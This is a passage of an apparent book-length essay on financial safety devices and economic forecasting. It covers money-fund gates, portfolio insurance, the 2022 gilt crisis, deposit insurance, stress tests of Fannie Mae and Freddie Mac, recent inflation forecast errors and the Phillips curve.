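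But a fund with few liquid assets is also weaker, and investors might leave it for that reason alone. European rules made it possible to test this. Funds based mainly in Ireland and Luxembourg sell to the same kind of institution, but only some of them may impose gates. The 20 funds that could impose gates lost 1.3 percentage points a day more than the nine that could not. If weakness had caused the run, the funds without gates should have lost more, because they had to hold only 15 per cent in liquid assets, compared with 30 per cent for the others.

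A difference in pricing could also explain this result. European funds with gates may promise a fixed share price, which gives investors a reason to leave before the promise breaks, while the others have prices that move. Cipriani and La Spada therefore looked at American institutional funds, which had gates but moving prices. Their losses were about as large as those of the gated European funds, which suggests that the gates were responsible rather than the fixed price. The researchers also allowed for the possibility that nervous, well-informed investors had chosen the riskier funds. They used a fund's fees and minimum investment as a measure of its investors, and the length of its loans and the borrowers' likelihood of default as a measure of its risk. The effect hardly changed.

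The comparison is convincing, although nine European funds are a small group. It does not imply that the gates caused the panic, because investors also fled funds without gates, though institutions left those funds more slowly.

Unlike the institutions, ordinary savers paid no attention to how close their fund was to the threshold, but they copied the institutions' withdrawals. They withdrew 13 per cent of the money in their funds if the same company also ran a prime fund for institutions, and 2 per cent if it did not. Withdrawals were also heavier at companies that offered many government funds, since clients could move to a safer fund without changing provider. So a safety rule can set off a run even if only some large investors know about it.

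The outflows ended after the Federal Reserve began lending against the funds' assets. In 2023 the SEC abolished the link between a fund's liquid assets and its use of gates, which suspend withdrawals. It required funds to hold more liquid assets and made institutional prime funds charge for withdrawals on days when many investors leave. A charge based on the cost of meeting withdrawals gives investors less reason to hurry than the risk that withdrawals will be suspended.

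### Protection that forces people to sell

Investors also create their own safety devices, and these can fail together. In the 1980s many American pension funds bought portfolio insurance, which was a trading rule rather than an insurance policy. The fund sold shares as prices fell, to keep its losses within a chosen limit.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $70 million. A simple version of the rule puts three times the difference, $90 million, into shares and leaves $10 million in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund's total drops to $91 million. The difference from $70 million is now $21 million, so the fund must sell $18 million of its $81 million in shares to get down to $63 million. If shares fall by another 10 per cent, it must sell $12.6 million more. The method protects the fund well, provided somebody is willing to buy at close to the current price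 each time.

By October 1987, funds with $60 billion to $90 billion in assets were following such rules. Shares fell by about 10 per cent in the days before the crash, and Brady's inquiry calculated that the rules required the funds to sell at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion, and other traders knew that the rest was coming. On 19 October the funds' selling made up a large share of futures trading.

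How much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash is still disputed. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who had invented and sold the strategy, pointed out that it accounted for only a modest part of that day's trading, and that share prices also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used it. Leland later showed with Gerard Gennotte how modest sales could still have a large effect. If other investors don't know that the sellers are following a rule, they may assume the sellers have bad news and refuse to buy. The economist Sanford Grossman had made a related point. When investors buy real insurance against a fall, its price rises, so everyone can see how many people want protection. They can't see this when investors follow private trading rules instead.

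British pension funds repeated the pattern in 2022 with an even more careful hedge. A pension scheme owes payments decades ahead, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. To offset this, many schemes used a strategy called liability-driven investment, putting money into funds that borrowed to buy long-term gilts, British government bonds that gain value when rates fall.

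A fund might have £100 million of its own and borrow £200 million to buy £300 million of gilts. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, those gilts lose roughly 20 per cent of their value, or £60 million. The fund then has £40 million of its own and £240 million of gilts. To restore its original ratio, it must either raise another £40 million from its pension schemes or sell £120 million of gilts, half of its holding. If it does neither, another rise of one point would wipe out its remaining £40 million.

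On 23 September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and long-term rates rose by more than a percentage point in a few days. This improved the pension schemes' finances, because higher rates reduced the cost of their future pensions by more than they lost on gilts. But the schemes could not supply cash as fast as the funds needed it, so the funds sold gilts, which pushed rates up and forced more sales. The Bank of England estimated that the funds were about to sell at least £50 billion of gilts in a short time, when investors normally traded about £12 billion of long gilts a day. Its staff later estimated that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

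On 28 September the Bank offered to buy gilts. It spent £19.3 billion over about two weeks, which stopped the spiral. It had sold all the gilts by the following January. British regulators now expect these funds to withstand a sudden rise in rates of at least 2.5 percentage points.

Each fund's hedge was sound on its own, like each bank's diversification in Haldane and May's example, but the hedges failed because so many funds had to sell the same bonds in the same week. Part of the remedy was a larger margin of safety, as an elevator engineer would recommend, but it also depended on a central bank that could buy bonds without limit.

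### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance is the most successful safety device in finance, and it works by removing the reason to rush to the bank. A bank lends out most of its deposits and would lose money if it had to sell those loans at once. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1,000, and the bank could raise only $70,000 by selling everything immediately. If they all ask for their money on the same day, the first 70 are paid in full and the last 30 get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to run should run too, even if the bank is sound. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in 1983. If the government guarantees every deposit, nobody gains by withdrawing early, so there is no run and the guarantee may never cost the government anything.

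Diamond and Dybvig also considered gates, which stop withdrawals after a fixed number. A gate can prevent a run, but only if the bank knows how many people truly need their money. If the bank guesses too low, it turns away people who need to pay rent.

In 1933 the United States tried both state-by-state and nationwide bank closures. In February Michigan closed its banks to protect them, and depositors in other states, fearing that their own banks would close too, rushed to withdraw their money. More states closed their banks, and the panic spread, a magnet effect on a national scale. On 6 March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. A week later the sound ones began to reopen, with a promise that the Federal Reserve would supply them with cash, and people brought back much of the money they had been hoarding. The nationwide halt worked because it left no open banks for depositors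 to run on and because they believed the promise.

Federal deposit insurance began on 1 January 1934. About 9,000 American banks had failed in the previous four years, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Insurance was not the only reason, since the weakest banks were already gone and inspectors had just checked the survivors. But runs by small depositors have been rare in the United States ever since.

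The drawback of deposit insurance is that depositors stop caring what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank's owners put in $5 million and insured depositors put in $95 million. Safe loans would turn the $100 million into $104 million, leaving the owners with $9 million after they repaid the depositors. A gamble would produce either $120 million or $70 million with equal chance, an average of only $95 million. The owners would still prefer the gamble, because they would get $25 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $12.5 million. If the gamble failed, the insurer would pay the missing $25 million. Without insurance, depositors would refuse to lend to such a bank or would demand much higher interest.

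In the 1980s, American savings banks used insured deposits to make risky property loans. High interest rates had already ruined many of them, so their owners had little left to lose. Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980, which made it easy for the banks to attract money for these loans. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Regulators were also to blame because they let insolvent banks stay open.

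Comparisons across countries suggest that deposit insurance raises risk in calm periods and reduces it in crises. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance, particularly where legal institutions were weak. Countries that expect trouble may be quicker to adopt insurance, which could explain part of the link. A later study by Demirgüç-Kunt, Deniz Anginer and Min Zhu found that banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk before the 2008 crisis but were more stable during it.

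Deposit insurance did not prevent a run on Silicon Valley Bank in California, which had lost heavily on long-term bonds when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. The insurance limit was by then $250,000 for each depositor, and about 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were above it, mostly the cash of technology companies. Small savers elsewhere had little reason to move their money, but depositors above the limit rushed to withdraw theirs, as Diamond and Dybvig would predict. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March and two days later promised to repay all depositors in full.

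That promise stopped the panic but may have weakened the limit. Large depositors now have some reason to expect a rescue next time, and the same expectation leads people to build on flood plains. Governments therefore combine insurance with rules that make owners risk more of their own money. In the example above, if the owners had put in $30 million and depositors $70 million, the owners would get $34 million from the safe loans and an average of $25 million from the gamble, so they would choose the safe loans on their own.

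### How often people cancel out their own protection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers behave somewhat like these bankers. The United States had required seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians did, as if drivers had used the extra safety to drive faster. Economists call this behaviour the Peltzman effect.

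Later research mostly finds that safety devices have a much smaller effect on risk-taking. If the effect were usually strong enough to cancel the devices' benefits, safety engineering would be pointless for cars as well as economies. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states, which made seat belts compulsory at different times. They found that greater belt use saved lives, though fewer than the government had predicted, and saw no significant sign of more dangerous driving. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets found only two that clearly supported the idea that helmets make cyclists more reckless.

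Some safety devices do lead people to take much more risk. In a Munich trial in the 1980s, some taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Their drivers braked more sharply and drove closer to other cars, and they had about as many accidents as drivers with ordinary brakes.

James Hedlund, who reviewed this research in 2000, thought people are most likely to offset a safety measure when they notice it, it changes how the activity feels, and they have both a reason and the freedom to take more risk. A taxi driver with better brakes can feel the difference and earns more by driving faster, whereas a cyclist in a helmet gains little from riding badly and would still be the one hurt in a crash.

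Money funds and banks fit this pattern. Institutional investors watched the 30 per cent line and had good reason to withdraw before a fund fell below it, while most savers did not know it existed. The owners of a nearly bankrupt savings bank could gamble, keep the winnings and leave the losses to the insurer. An insured saver with $5,000 in the same bank could benefit from the guarantee only by ignoring the bank's troubles, as the government intended.

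On Hedlund's account, a basic income should cause a moderate reaction. Everyone would notice it, and most people have some freedom to work less, but those who do so bear most of the cost themselves in lost pay. This fits the American trial of $1,000 a month, in which households cut back their work only moderately. The cutback left most of the protection in place, whereas Peltzman reported a complete offset.

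## Forecasts and stress tests compared with what happened

Engineers trust an elevator's safety gear partly because they test it. Economists can rarely run such tests, but they publish predictions that anyone can later compare with what happened. The comparison matters most for rare bad years, because that is when a safety device is needed.

### Recessions seen a year ahead

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year. This happened 153 times, or in 12 per cent of country-years. The table shows how the average private forecast did at four dates. A false alarm is a forecast of falling output for a year in which output grew.

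| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

In January 2008, forecasters on average expected the United States economy to grow by about 3 per cent in 2009, but output fell by about 3 per cent. Official forecasters did no better. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) foresaw six of 153 recessions in April of the year before each one.

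The economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF was predicting fewer than a quarter of recessions even in the spring of the year they happened (BNN Bloomberg, 2019), whereas An and colleagues put the share at about half. Brigden's count includes many small countries, such as Nauru, whose economies depend on one or two exports and are hard to forecast.

In one respect, these numbers make forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose an economist knows that next year brings a 20 per cent chance of a 2 per cent fall in output and an 80 per cent chance of 3 per cent growth. The best single forecast is the average, 2 per cent growth, which will miss every recession. A forecaster who understood the risks perfectly could therefore have a record much like the first row of the table. The few warnings that forecasters gave in the April before were also informative, because 5 of the 13 came true, about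 38 per cent, compared with a usual recession rate of 12 per cent.

The way forecasters revised their numbers is harder to excuse. In 134 of the 153 recessions, they had already lowered the forecast between April and October of the year before, but by far too little, and they kept lowering it in small steps. If they had fully taken in each piece of news, the direction of one revision would not have helped predict the direction of the next. They were just as slow to recognise booms, which An and colleagues take as a sign that forecasters lack information or good enough models, since fear of looking foolish would explain missed recessions better than missed booms.

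Overly optimistic forecasts can themselves do damage. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and budget trouble were more likely in countries whose growth the IMF had previously overestimated. Presumably governments and households had borrowed against income they never received.

### Not knowing where the economy stands now

A central bank that follows the Taylor rule needs to know the current output gap, even before it forecasts anything. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, compared estimates made at the time with estimates of the same quarters made years later. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves, and they persisted for a long time. Most of the revision came from the difficulty of estimating the trend at the end of a series, before later data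 are available, and only a small part came from corrections to the published statistics.

Suppose output is 100, then 102, then 104, and then 103. If the trend is still rising by 2 a year, output is 3 below normal and the economy needs stimulus. If a lasting slowdown in productivity has begun, 103 may be the new normal, and stimulus would only raise prices. The figures are the same in both cases, so economists can't tell which is right until they have data from the next few years. Under the Taylor rule, misjudging the gap between actual and normal output by 3 points shifts the interest rate by 1.5 points.

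In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many measures of the output gap predict inflation quite well with hindsight, but that the estimates available to forecasters at the time did much worse. An economist who tests a rule on revised data is therefore using information that no central banker had.

### How much budget cuts hurt

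The multiplier is how much output changes when a government changes its spending or taxes by one unit. If it is 0.5, a budget cut worth 1 per cent of national income lowers output by 0.5 per cent. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh reported in 2012 and 2013 that forecasters had been using a multiplier of about 0.5 for Europe when the true one was much higher.

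They tested the forecasters' multiplier indirectly, by checking whether growth in 28 European countries had fallen furthest short of forecasts where governments planned the largest cuts. If forecasters had used the right multiplier, the forecast errors would have been unrelated to the size of the planned cuts. CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting office, repeated the test with later data and two more periods.

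| Forecast period | Extra output lost for each 1% of national income in planned cuts (Blanchard and Leigh) | The same, in the Dutch update |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 2010–11 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| 2011–12 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 2012–13 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 2013–14 | – | about 0 |
| 2014–15 | – | about 0 |

By Blanchard and Leigh's estimates for 2010–11, a country planning cuts of 3 per cent of national income would have expected to lose 1.5 per cent of its output but would have lost about 4.8 per cent. That is a large error for a government deciding how fast to reduce its deficit.

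The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, disagreed, arguing that the result depended on including Greece. It said forecasters' main mistake was assuming that the euro crisis would fade and governments' borrowing costs would fall. The countries with the largest planned cuts were often the ones in the worst financial trouble, so the damage attributed to the cuts may have come from the crisis.

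The Dutch update doesn't settle the question, but it narrows the claim to 2009 to 2011, when the effect is strong. In the later periods the effect is weak or absent. By 2013 forecasters may have learned from the criticism, or the conditions that made cuts so harmful may have passed, although output in the euro area was still well below normal. The evidence fits a multiplier that varies with circumstances more than engineers would accept in an elevator brake's grip, so a number that is right in one year can be badly wrong in another.

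### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

A stress test calculates whether an institution would survive a specified bad event, and it is probably the closest thing in finance to a load test on an elevator. The first American attempt to set a firm's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, with a stress test applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. By June 2008, these two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in home loans made by banks.

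In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the pair, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to design the test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe what it built over almost a decade:

1. OFHEO estimated how often borrowers defaulted, depending on such things as the age of the loan and its size compared with the price of the house. It used loans made between 1979 and 1997.
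2. Each quarter it applied these estimates to the loans the companies then held or guaranteed.
3. It assumed ten bad years, in which house prices followed their path in Texas and the neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, and interest rates rose or fell sharply.
4. It added up the losses on foreclosed homes and subtracted the companies' fees. Each company needed enough capital to get through the ten years, plus 30 per cent for mismanagement and similar risks.

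The test took effect in 2002. The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded, in a paper that Fannie Mae published, that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero." Based on their own reported figures, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both passed by a wide margin in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into the two companies.

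OFHEO never re-estimated its default model. Frame and colleagues ran the model with the actual later path of house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model itself. They concentrated on 30-year fixed-rate loans, about three-quarters of the business. At the end of 2007 the model implied that about 0.5 per cent of loans would default within two years, but about 2 per cent did. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90 per cent of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

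Re-estimating the model every quarter, using only data that OFHEO could have had, halved the errors during the housing bust. A third version added local unemployment, county house prices and borrowers' credit scores. The table shows when each version, run with OFHEO's own bad scenario, would have implied losses above the legal minimum capital of 0.45 per cent of the loans.

| Version of the model | First quarter with losses above the minimum | Losses by September 2008, as a share of loans |
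|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | July to September 2008 | 0.5% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | October to December 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | about the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell 11 per cent from their peak, compared with 18 per cent in the real bust. Frame and colleagues don't count this as a flaw in itself, because a regulator that prepares for every imaginable disaster would make home loans very expensive. The scenario's 2 per cent rise in prices over the first ten quarters is harder to defend, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years. With the actual path of prices, the best version of the model would have given a warning in late 2006.

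The third mistaken assumption was that the companies would make no new loans during the ten years. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave new lending out because any assumption about it would be speculative. But more than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them. Even the improved versions imply that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which is not believable.

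OFHEO had legal and political reasons to leave the model alone. The law required a test that anyone could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and could change one only through a cumbersome public process. The companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. In 2005, after OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its budget included a condition that its director be replaced.

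Publishing the test also let the companies see which risks it ignored, another example of Goodhart's law. But Frame and colleagues found only a modest decline in the quality of the loans, so deliberate exploitation was probably not the main cause. An up-to-date test in 2006 or 2007 would have forced the companies to raise a lot of capital quickly or lend less, which might have brought the housing crisis forward.

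Regulators did much better in 2009 with a test of the 19 largest American banks, which restored some confidence in the banks. But that test came after the crash had started, and the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that failed it and could not raise money elsewhere. The Federal Reserve has run such tests every year since 2011, and in October 2025 it proposed publishing its models in detail and inviting comments on them. That would be fairer to the banks, but judging by OFHEO's experience, it could also make the models harder to change.

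The choice of scenario is still a weak point in stress tests. In early 2022 the Fed's severe scenario had short-term interest rates staying near zero. Over the following year the Fed raised them above 4.5 per cent, and the resulting losses on bonds ruined Silicon Valley Bank. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing it would have shown little about the danger from rising rates. OFHEO's test, for all its faults, had covered both rising and falling rates.

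### What the Fed expected from a fall in house prices

Federal Reserve economists considered a fall in house prices roughly the size of the one that occurred. Slides from the *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005) include simulations by John Williams, then at the San Francisco Fed, of prices dropping 20 per cent below the staff's forecast by the end of 2007. In the worst of his three versions, frightened households also cut their spending and long-term borrowing costs rose. Unemployment reached about 6 per cent if the Fed followed a Taylor rule, and hardly rose if it cut rates early and hard. Williams thought overvalued shares had been a potential problem twice as large in 2000.

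In September 2007 Federal Reserve governor Frederic Mishkin presented similar results from the Fed's main model. A 20 per cent fall in house prices over two years lowered output by 0.5 per cent after three years, or by 1.5 per cent when he made the effects of housing stronger. With the best possible policy, the loss was between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, partly because households in the model cut their spending so slowly that the Fed had plenty of time to respond.

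In reality output fell by about 4 per cent and unemployment reached 10 per cent, although the Fed cut its rate almost to zero. *Implications of household-level evidence for policy models* (Muellbauer, 2020) explains that models of this type fail to capture the effects of credit, and the way falling property values and shrinking credit made each other worse. At the 2005 meeting another Fed economist, Andreas Lehnert, had estimated that a 30 per cent fall in house prices would leave about a third of mortgage borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. The simulations had no good way to trace how those losses would affect the banks and, through them, the rest of the economy.

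OFHEO could have found much of its error by looking at new data, but the Fed's model would have needed a part that modelers had no reason to add in calm years. Mishkin told his audience that "blindly following the prescriptions in macroeconometric models" was dangerous, and admitted that the Fed's models could not explain the housing boom and bust already under way.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

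In June 2021 the typical Fed policymaker expected inflation of 2.1 per cent in 2022, and it was nearly 6. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 4 per cent, and in October 2022 it passed 11. In December 2021, with prices already rising quickly, staff at the European Central Bank forecast inflation of 3.2 per cent for 2022, and it was 8.4.

Some of this was bad luck, since no economic model could have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which sharply raised European gas prices. But inflation was well above forecast before the invasion, and it then lasted longer than energy prices alone would explain. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank relied too much on "anchored expectations", the idea that firms and households would go on expecting 2 per cent inflation whatever happened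 to prices. That idea had worked well for about twenty-five years, but nothing had tested it severely in that time.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman during the 2008 crisis, to review its forecasting methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), made 12 recommendations, including better models and software, and more scenarios showing what would happen if an assumption proved wrong. He also recommended putting less emphasis on the central forecast, which assumes that interest rates will follow the path traders expect even when the Bank's own committee expects something else. Another recommendation was to drop the fan chart, a forecast with shaded bands for the likely range of outcomes.

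The Bank of England has since changed a good deal, and its staff now examine their own mistakes publicly in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Bernanke had asked them to identify errors that unexpected changes in energy prices or interest rates could not explain, since those reveal a faulty model. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected the reactions of economists who follow the Bank closely. Many wanted changes that his review had left out, such as giving the staff ownership of the forecast or having the committee publish its preferred path for interest rates.

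Replacing the fan chart with scenarios makes the Bank's record harder to check. Outcomes should fall inside a 90 per cent band about nine times in ten, and outsiders can count whether they do. Scenarios without probabilities can't be checked this way, because hardly any outcome could show them to be wrong.

The Fed had changed its strategy just before inflation rose. American inflation had been below the 2 per cent target for most of the 2010s, and in August 2020 the Fed announced that after such periods it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for some time. It also said it would respond when employment was too low, but no longer simply because employment seemed too high. It kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when consumer prices had risen almost 8 per cent in a year.

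The 2020 strategy probably contributed to the delay, but it cannot explain most of the error, because central banks that had made no such promise also forecast badly. The Bank of England first raised its rate in December 2021, and the European Central Bank waited until July 2022. Like OFHEO's default model, the Fed's strategy suited the years its designers had studied. The Fed dropped both changes in August 2025, and its chairman, Jerome Powell, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant.

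### The record for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were fairly good, despite large new American tariffs. In December 2024 Fed policymakers expected inflation of 2.5 per cent and unemployment of 4.3 per cent at the end of 2025. A year later they put the figures at 2.9 and 4.5. The Bank of England forecast in February 2025 that inflation would peak at 3.7 per cent that autumn, and it reached 3.8. The largest mistake was the IMF's decision to cut its forecast for world growth in 2025 from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent after the tariff announcements in April. Growth turned out close to the original forecast.

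In February 2026 the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) mentioned the risk that weak demand would leave inflation below 2 per cent. Then war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies. The Bank's April report set out three scenarios, and even in the mildest, according to Reuters (2026), inflation would peak a little above 3.5 per cent at the end of the year. Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's committee, points out in the speech *Central reservations* that the April report contained no central forecast. By July the Bank was again publishing a central projection, alongside scenarios.

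Leaving out the central forecast was honest, because nobody knew how long the war would last, but it gave people less help deciding whether to take out a mortgage.

### Being wrong and being too sure

A forecast can be wrong without its author having made a mistake. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* makes this point about the output gap. An estimate of −1 that later becomes +1 is not a mistake if the economist had said the gap was probably between −3 and +2. Engineers routinely add a margin to cover uncertain numbers, and the dangerous error is making that margin too small.

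Professional forecasters tend to make their margins of error too small. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which American economists assign probabilities to ranges of growth, inflation and unemployment. On average, the forecasters were 53 per cent confident in their predictions, which were correct 23 per cent of the time. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked finance executives for ranges that would contain the stock market's return with 80 per cent probability. The return fell inside those ranges 36 per cent of the time.

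Forecasting models can be overconfident. In October 2022 a Bloomberg Economics model put the chance of an American recession within a year at 100 per cent, but the economy grew by almost 3 per cent in 2023.

Nobody can measure overconfidence about rare events very precisely, however. If a central bank's 90 per cent bands are correct and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least five misses in ten is about one in 600. But inflation that is far too high in one quarter is usually still too high in the next, so eight misses in a row from 2021 to 2023 may be little more evidence of overconfidence than a single miss. A central bank might see only two or three shocks of that size in a generation.

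### Whether judgement does better

Mishkin reasonably concluded that central bankers need judgement as well as models. People who rely on judgement alone also have a poor record, which weakens the case some critics make for abandoning models. Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about twenty years, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat most of the experts.

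Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak compared forecasts of growth and inflation from a modern central-bank model, a statistical method, and the Fed's staff, who adjust their numbers by judgement. All three did very badly. The data came mostly from the calm years before 2008, when there was little to predict beyond random variation.

However, Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei found that surveys of forecasters predicted American inflation better than the statistical models they tried. These forecasters mostly use models themselves, so the result supports using judgement to adjust a model more than doing without one.

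Models also make it easier to find out why a forecast failed. Frame and colleagues could identify OFHEO's three bad assumptions, and calculate the effect of two of them, because OFHEO had written everything down. Nobody can do the same for the investors and rating agencies who simply felt that house prices would not fall nationwide.

A simple model can be useful. At the Fed's June 2005 meeting, Joshua Gallin compared house prices with rents, much as an investor compares share prices with dividends, and reported that homes might be overvalued by as much as 20 per cent. His ratio was a better warning than the large simulations the committee saw the same day.

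## Governments that steered by model: demand management, Soviet planning and China's birth targets

In the second half of the twentieth century, the American, Soviet and Chinese governments acted on calculations of how an economy or a population would behave. The results are now standard examples of economic engineering gone wrong, though historians still disagree about how much the calculations contributed to them.

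### The Phillips curve as a menu

In 1958 Bill Phillips, who built the water machine, published a plot of British wage growth against unemployment for 1861 to 1913. King (2008) recounts in *The Phillips Curve and U.S. Macroeconomic Policy* that Phillips averaged the figures into six points and drew a curve through them. By his formula, wages hold steady when unemployment is about 5.5 per cent and rise by just under 2 per cent a year when it is 2.5 per cent.

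Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, economists at MIT, looked for the same pattern in American data for a conference in December 1959. *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve* (Hoover 2014) reconstructs their method. If workers produce 2.5 per cent more each year, firms can raise wages by 2.5 per cent without increasing the cost of each item, so Samuelson and Solow subtracted 2.5 percentage points from wage growth to get inflation.

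| Unemployment | Wage growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 4.5% |
| 5.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 8% | 0 | −2.5% |

They called the resulting curve a "menu" of choices, but with heavy caveats. The American data had "points all over the place", and they described their figures as guesses about the next few years. They also warned that policy could move the curve. A few years of high unemployment might improve the choices by lowering people's expectations of inflation, or worsen them by leaving more people permanently out of work.

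President Kennedy's economic advisers set a target of 4 per cent unemployment in the 1962 *Economic Report of the President*. Solow was on their staff and Samuelson was a consultant. *The Cycle of Rules and Discretion in Economic Policy* (National Affairs) quotes their argument that the government should change taxes and spending quickly and be "equally able to reverse its actions as circumstances change," an approach people later called fine-tuning.

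Demand management seemed to work for several years. Unemployment fell from 5.5 per cent in 1963 to 3.5 in 1968, while inflation rose from 1.5 per cent to nearly 4. Okun called the activist strategy "the key that unlocked the door to sustained expansion in the 1960s." The Mises Institute's *The Skyscraper Curse*, a hostile source, quotes the line against him because a recession began at about the time his book came out. Okun (1972) defended the record in *Have Fiscal and/or Monetary Policies Failed*, pointing out that economists after the war had mainly hoped to avoid another Great Depression, and that annual output had since fallen only three times in 25 years.

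By 1969 officials were using models that included a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. King describes three, including those of the Federal Reserve and the executive branch. On average, they implied that the United States could permanently keep unemployment at 3.5 per cent instead of 6 if it accepted inflation of 4.5 per cent instead of 1.

Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that this trade-off would not last, because workers care about what their wages will buy. Suppose inflation equals the rate people expect when unemployment is 5 per cent, and is one point higher for each point unemployment falls below that. Suppose also that people expect last year's rate. Starting from 2 per cent inflation, a government that holds unemployment at 4 per cent gets inflation of 3 per cent, then 4, then 5. If it then lets unemployment return to 5 per cent, inflation stays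 at 5, and lowering it takes a period of unemployment above 5 per cent.

Solow and Robert Gordon tested the argument by estimating how much of expected inflation ended up in wages. If all of it did, there was no lasting trade-off, but they found that clearly less than all of it did. Thomas Sargent and Robert Lucas replied that the test would have given this result even if Friedman was right. Bursts of inflation had usually faded, so sensible people did not expect a high rate to last, and in the test their forecasts looked like indifference to inflation. King cites Bennett McCallum, who used the data to calculate how much of a rise in inflation would persist. The share was about a third in 1966–67, two-thirds in 1968–70, and nearly all from 1973 to 1980. The evidence for the trade-off disappeared as governments relied on it, which is what the Lucas critique predicts.

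In 1964 inflation was about 1 per cent and unemployment 5 per cent. According to Bryan's *The Great Inflation*, ten years later inflation was over 12 per cent and unemployment over 7 per cent, and in the summer of 1980 inflation was about 14.5 per cent and unemployment over 7.5 per cent. On Samuelson and Solow's curve, 7 per cent unemployment corresponded to falling prices.

In August 1971 President Nixon tried to suppress inflation directly by freezing wages and prices for 90 days, and controls of varying strictness followed until 1974. Bryan judges that they slowed price rises only temporarily and worsened shortages of food and energy. In 1978 Congress set a goal of 4 per cent unemployment by 1983 and no inflation by 1988. Unemployment in 1983 was nearly 10 per cent, because the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker had raised interest rates high enough to bring inflation down. In 1978 Okun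 had averaged six studies and found that an extra point of unemployment for a year would lower inflation by only 0.3 points. At that rate, cutting inflation by 6 points would require, for example, four extra points of unemployment for five years. The actual increase in unemployment was large, but smaller than such estimates implied.

Oil, the most popular rival explanation for the 1970s, made the inflation worse but cannot have started it. Inflation was already above 6 per cent in 1970, and Levin and Taylor (2009), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, found that people's long-run expectations of inflation rose markedly between 1965 and 1969. The price of oil did not quadruple until 1973–74, and it tripled after the Iranian revolution of 1979. A jump in energy costs can raise prices and unemployment together, and Gordon also points to crop failures and the price controls themselves.

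Politics and bad data are more likely explanations for how the inflation started. President Johnson paid for the Vietnam War and large social programmes at the same time, and the Federal Reserve avoided raising interest rates while the Treasury was selling debt. Officials also overestimated how much the economy could produce, as Orphanides showed, so even a policymaker who accepted Friedman's theory might have set policy too loose.

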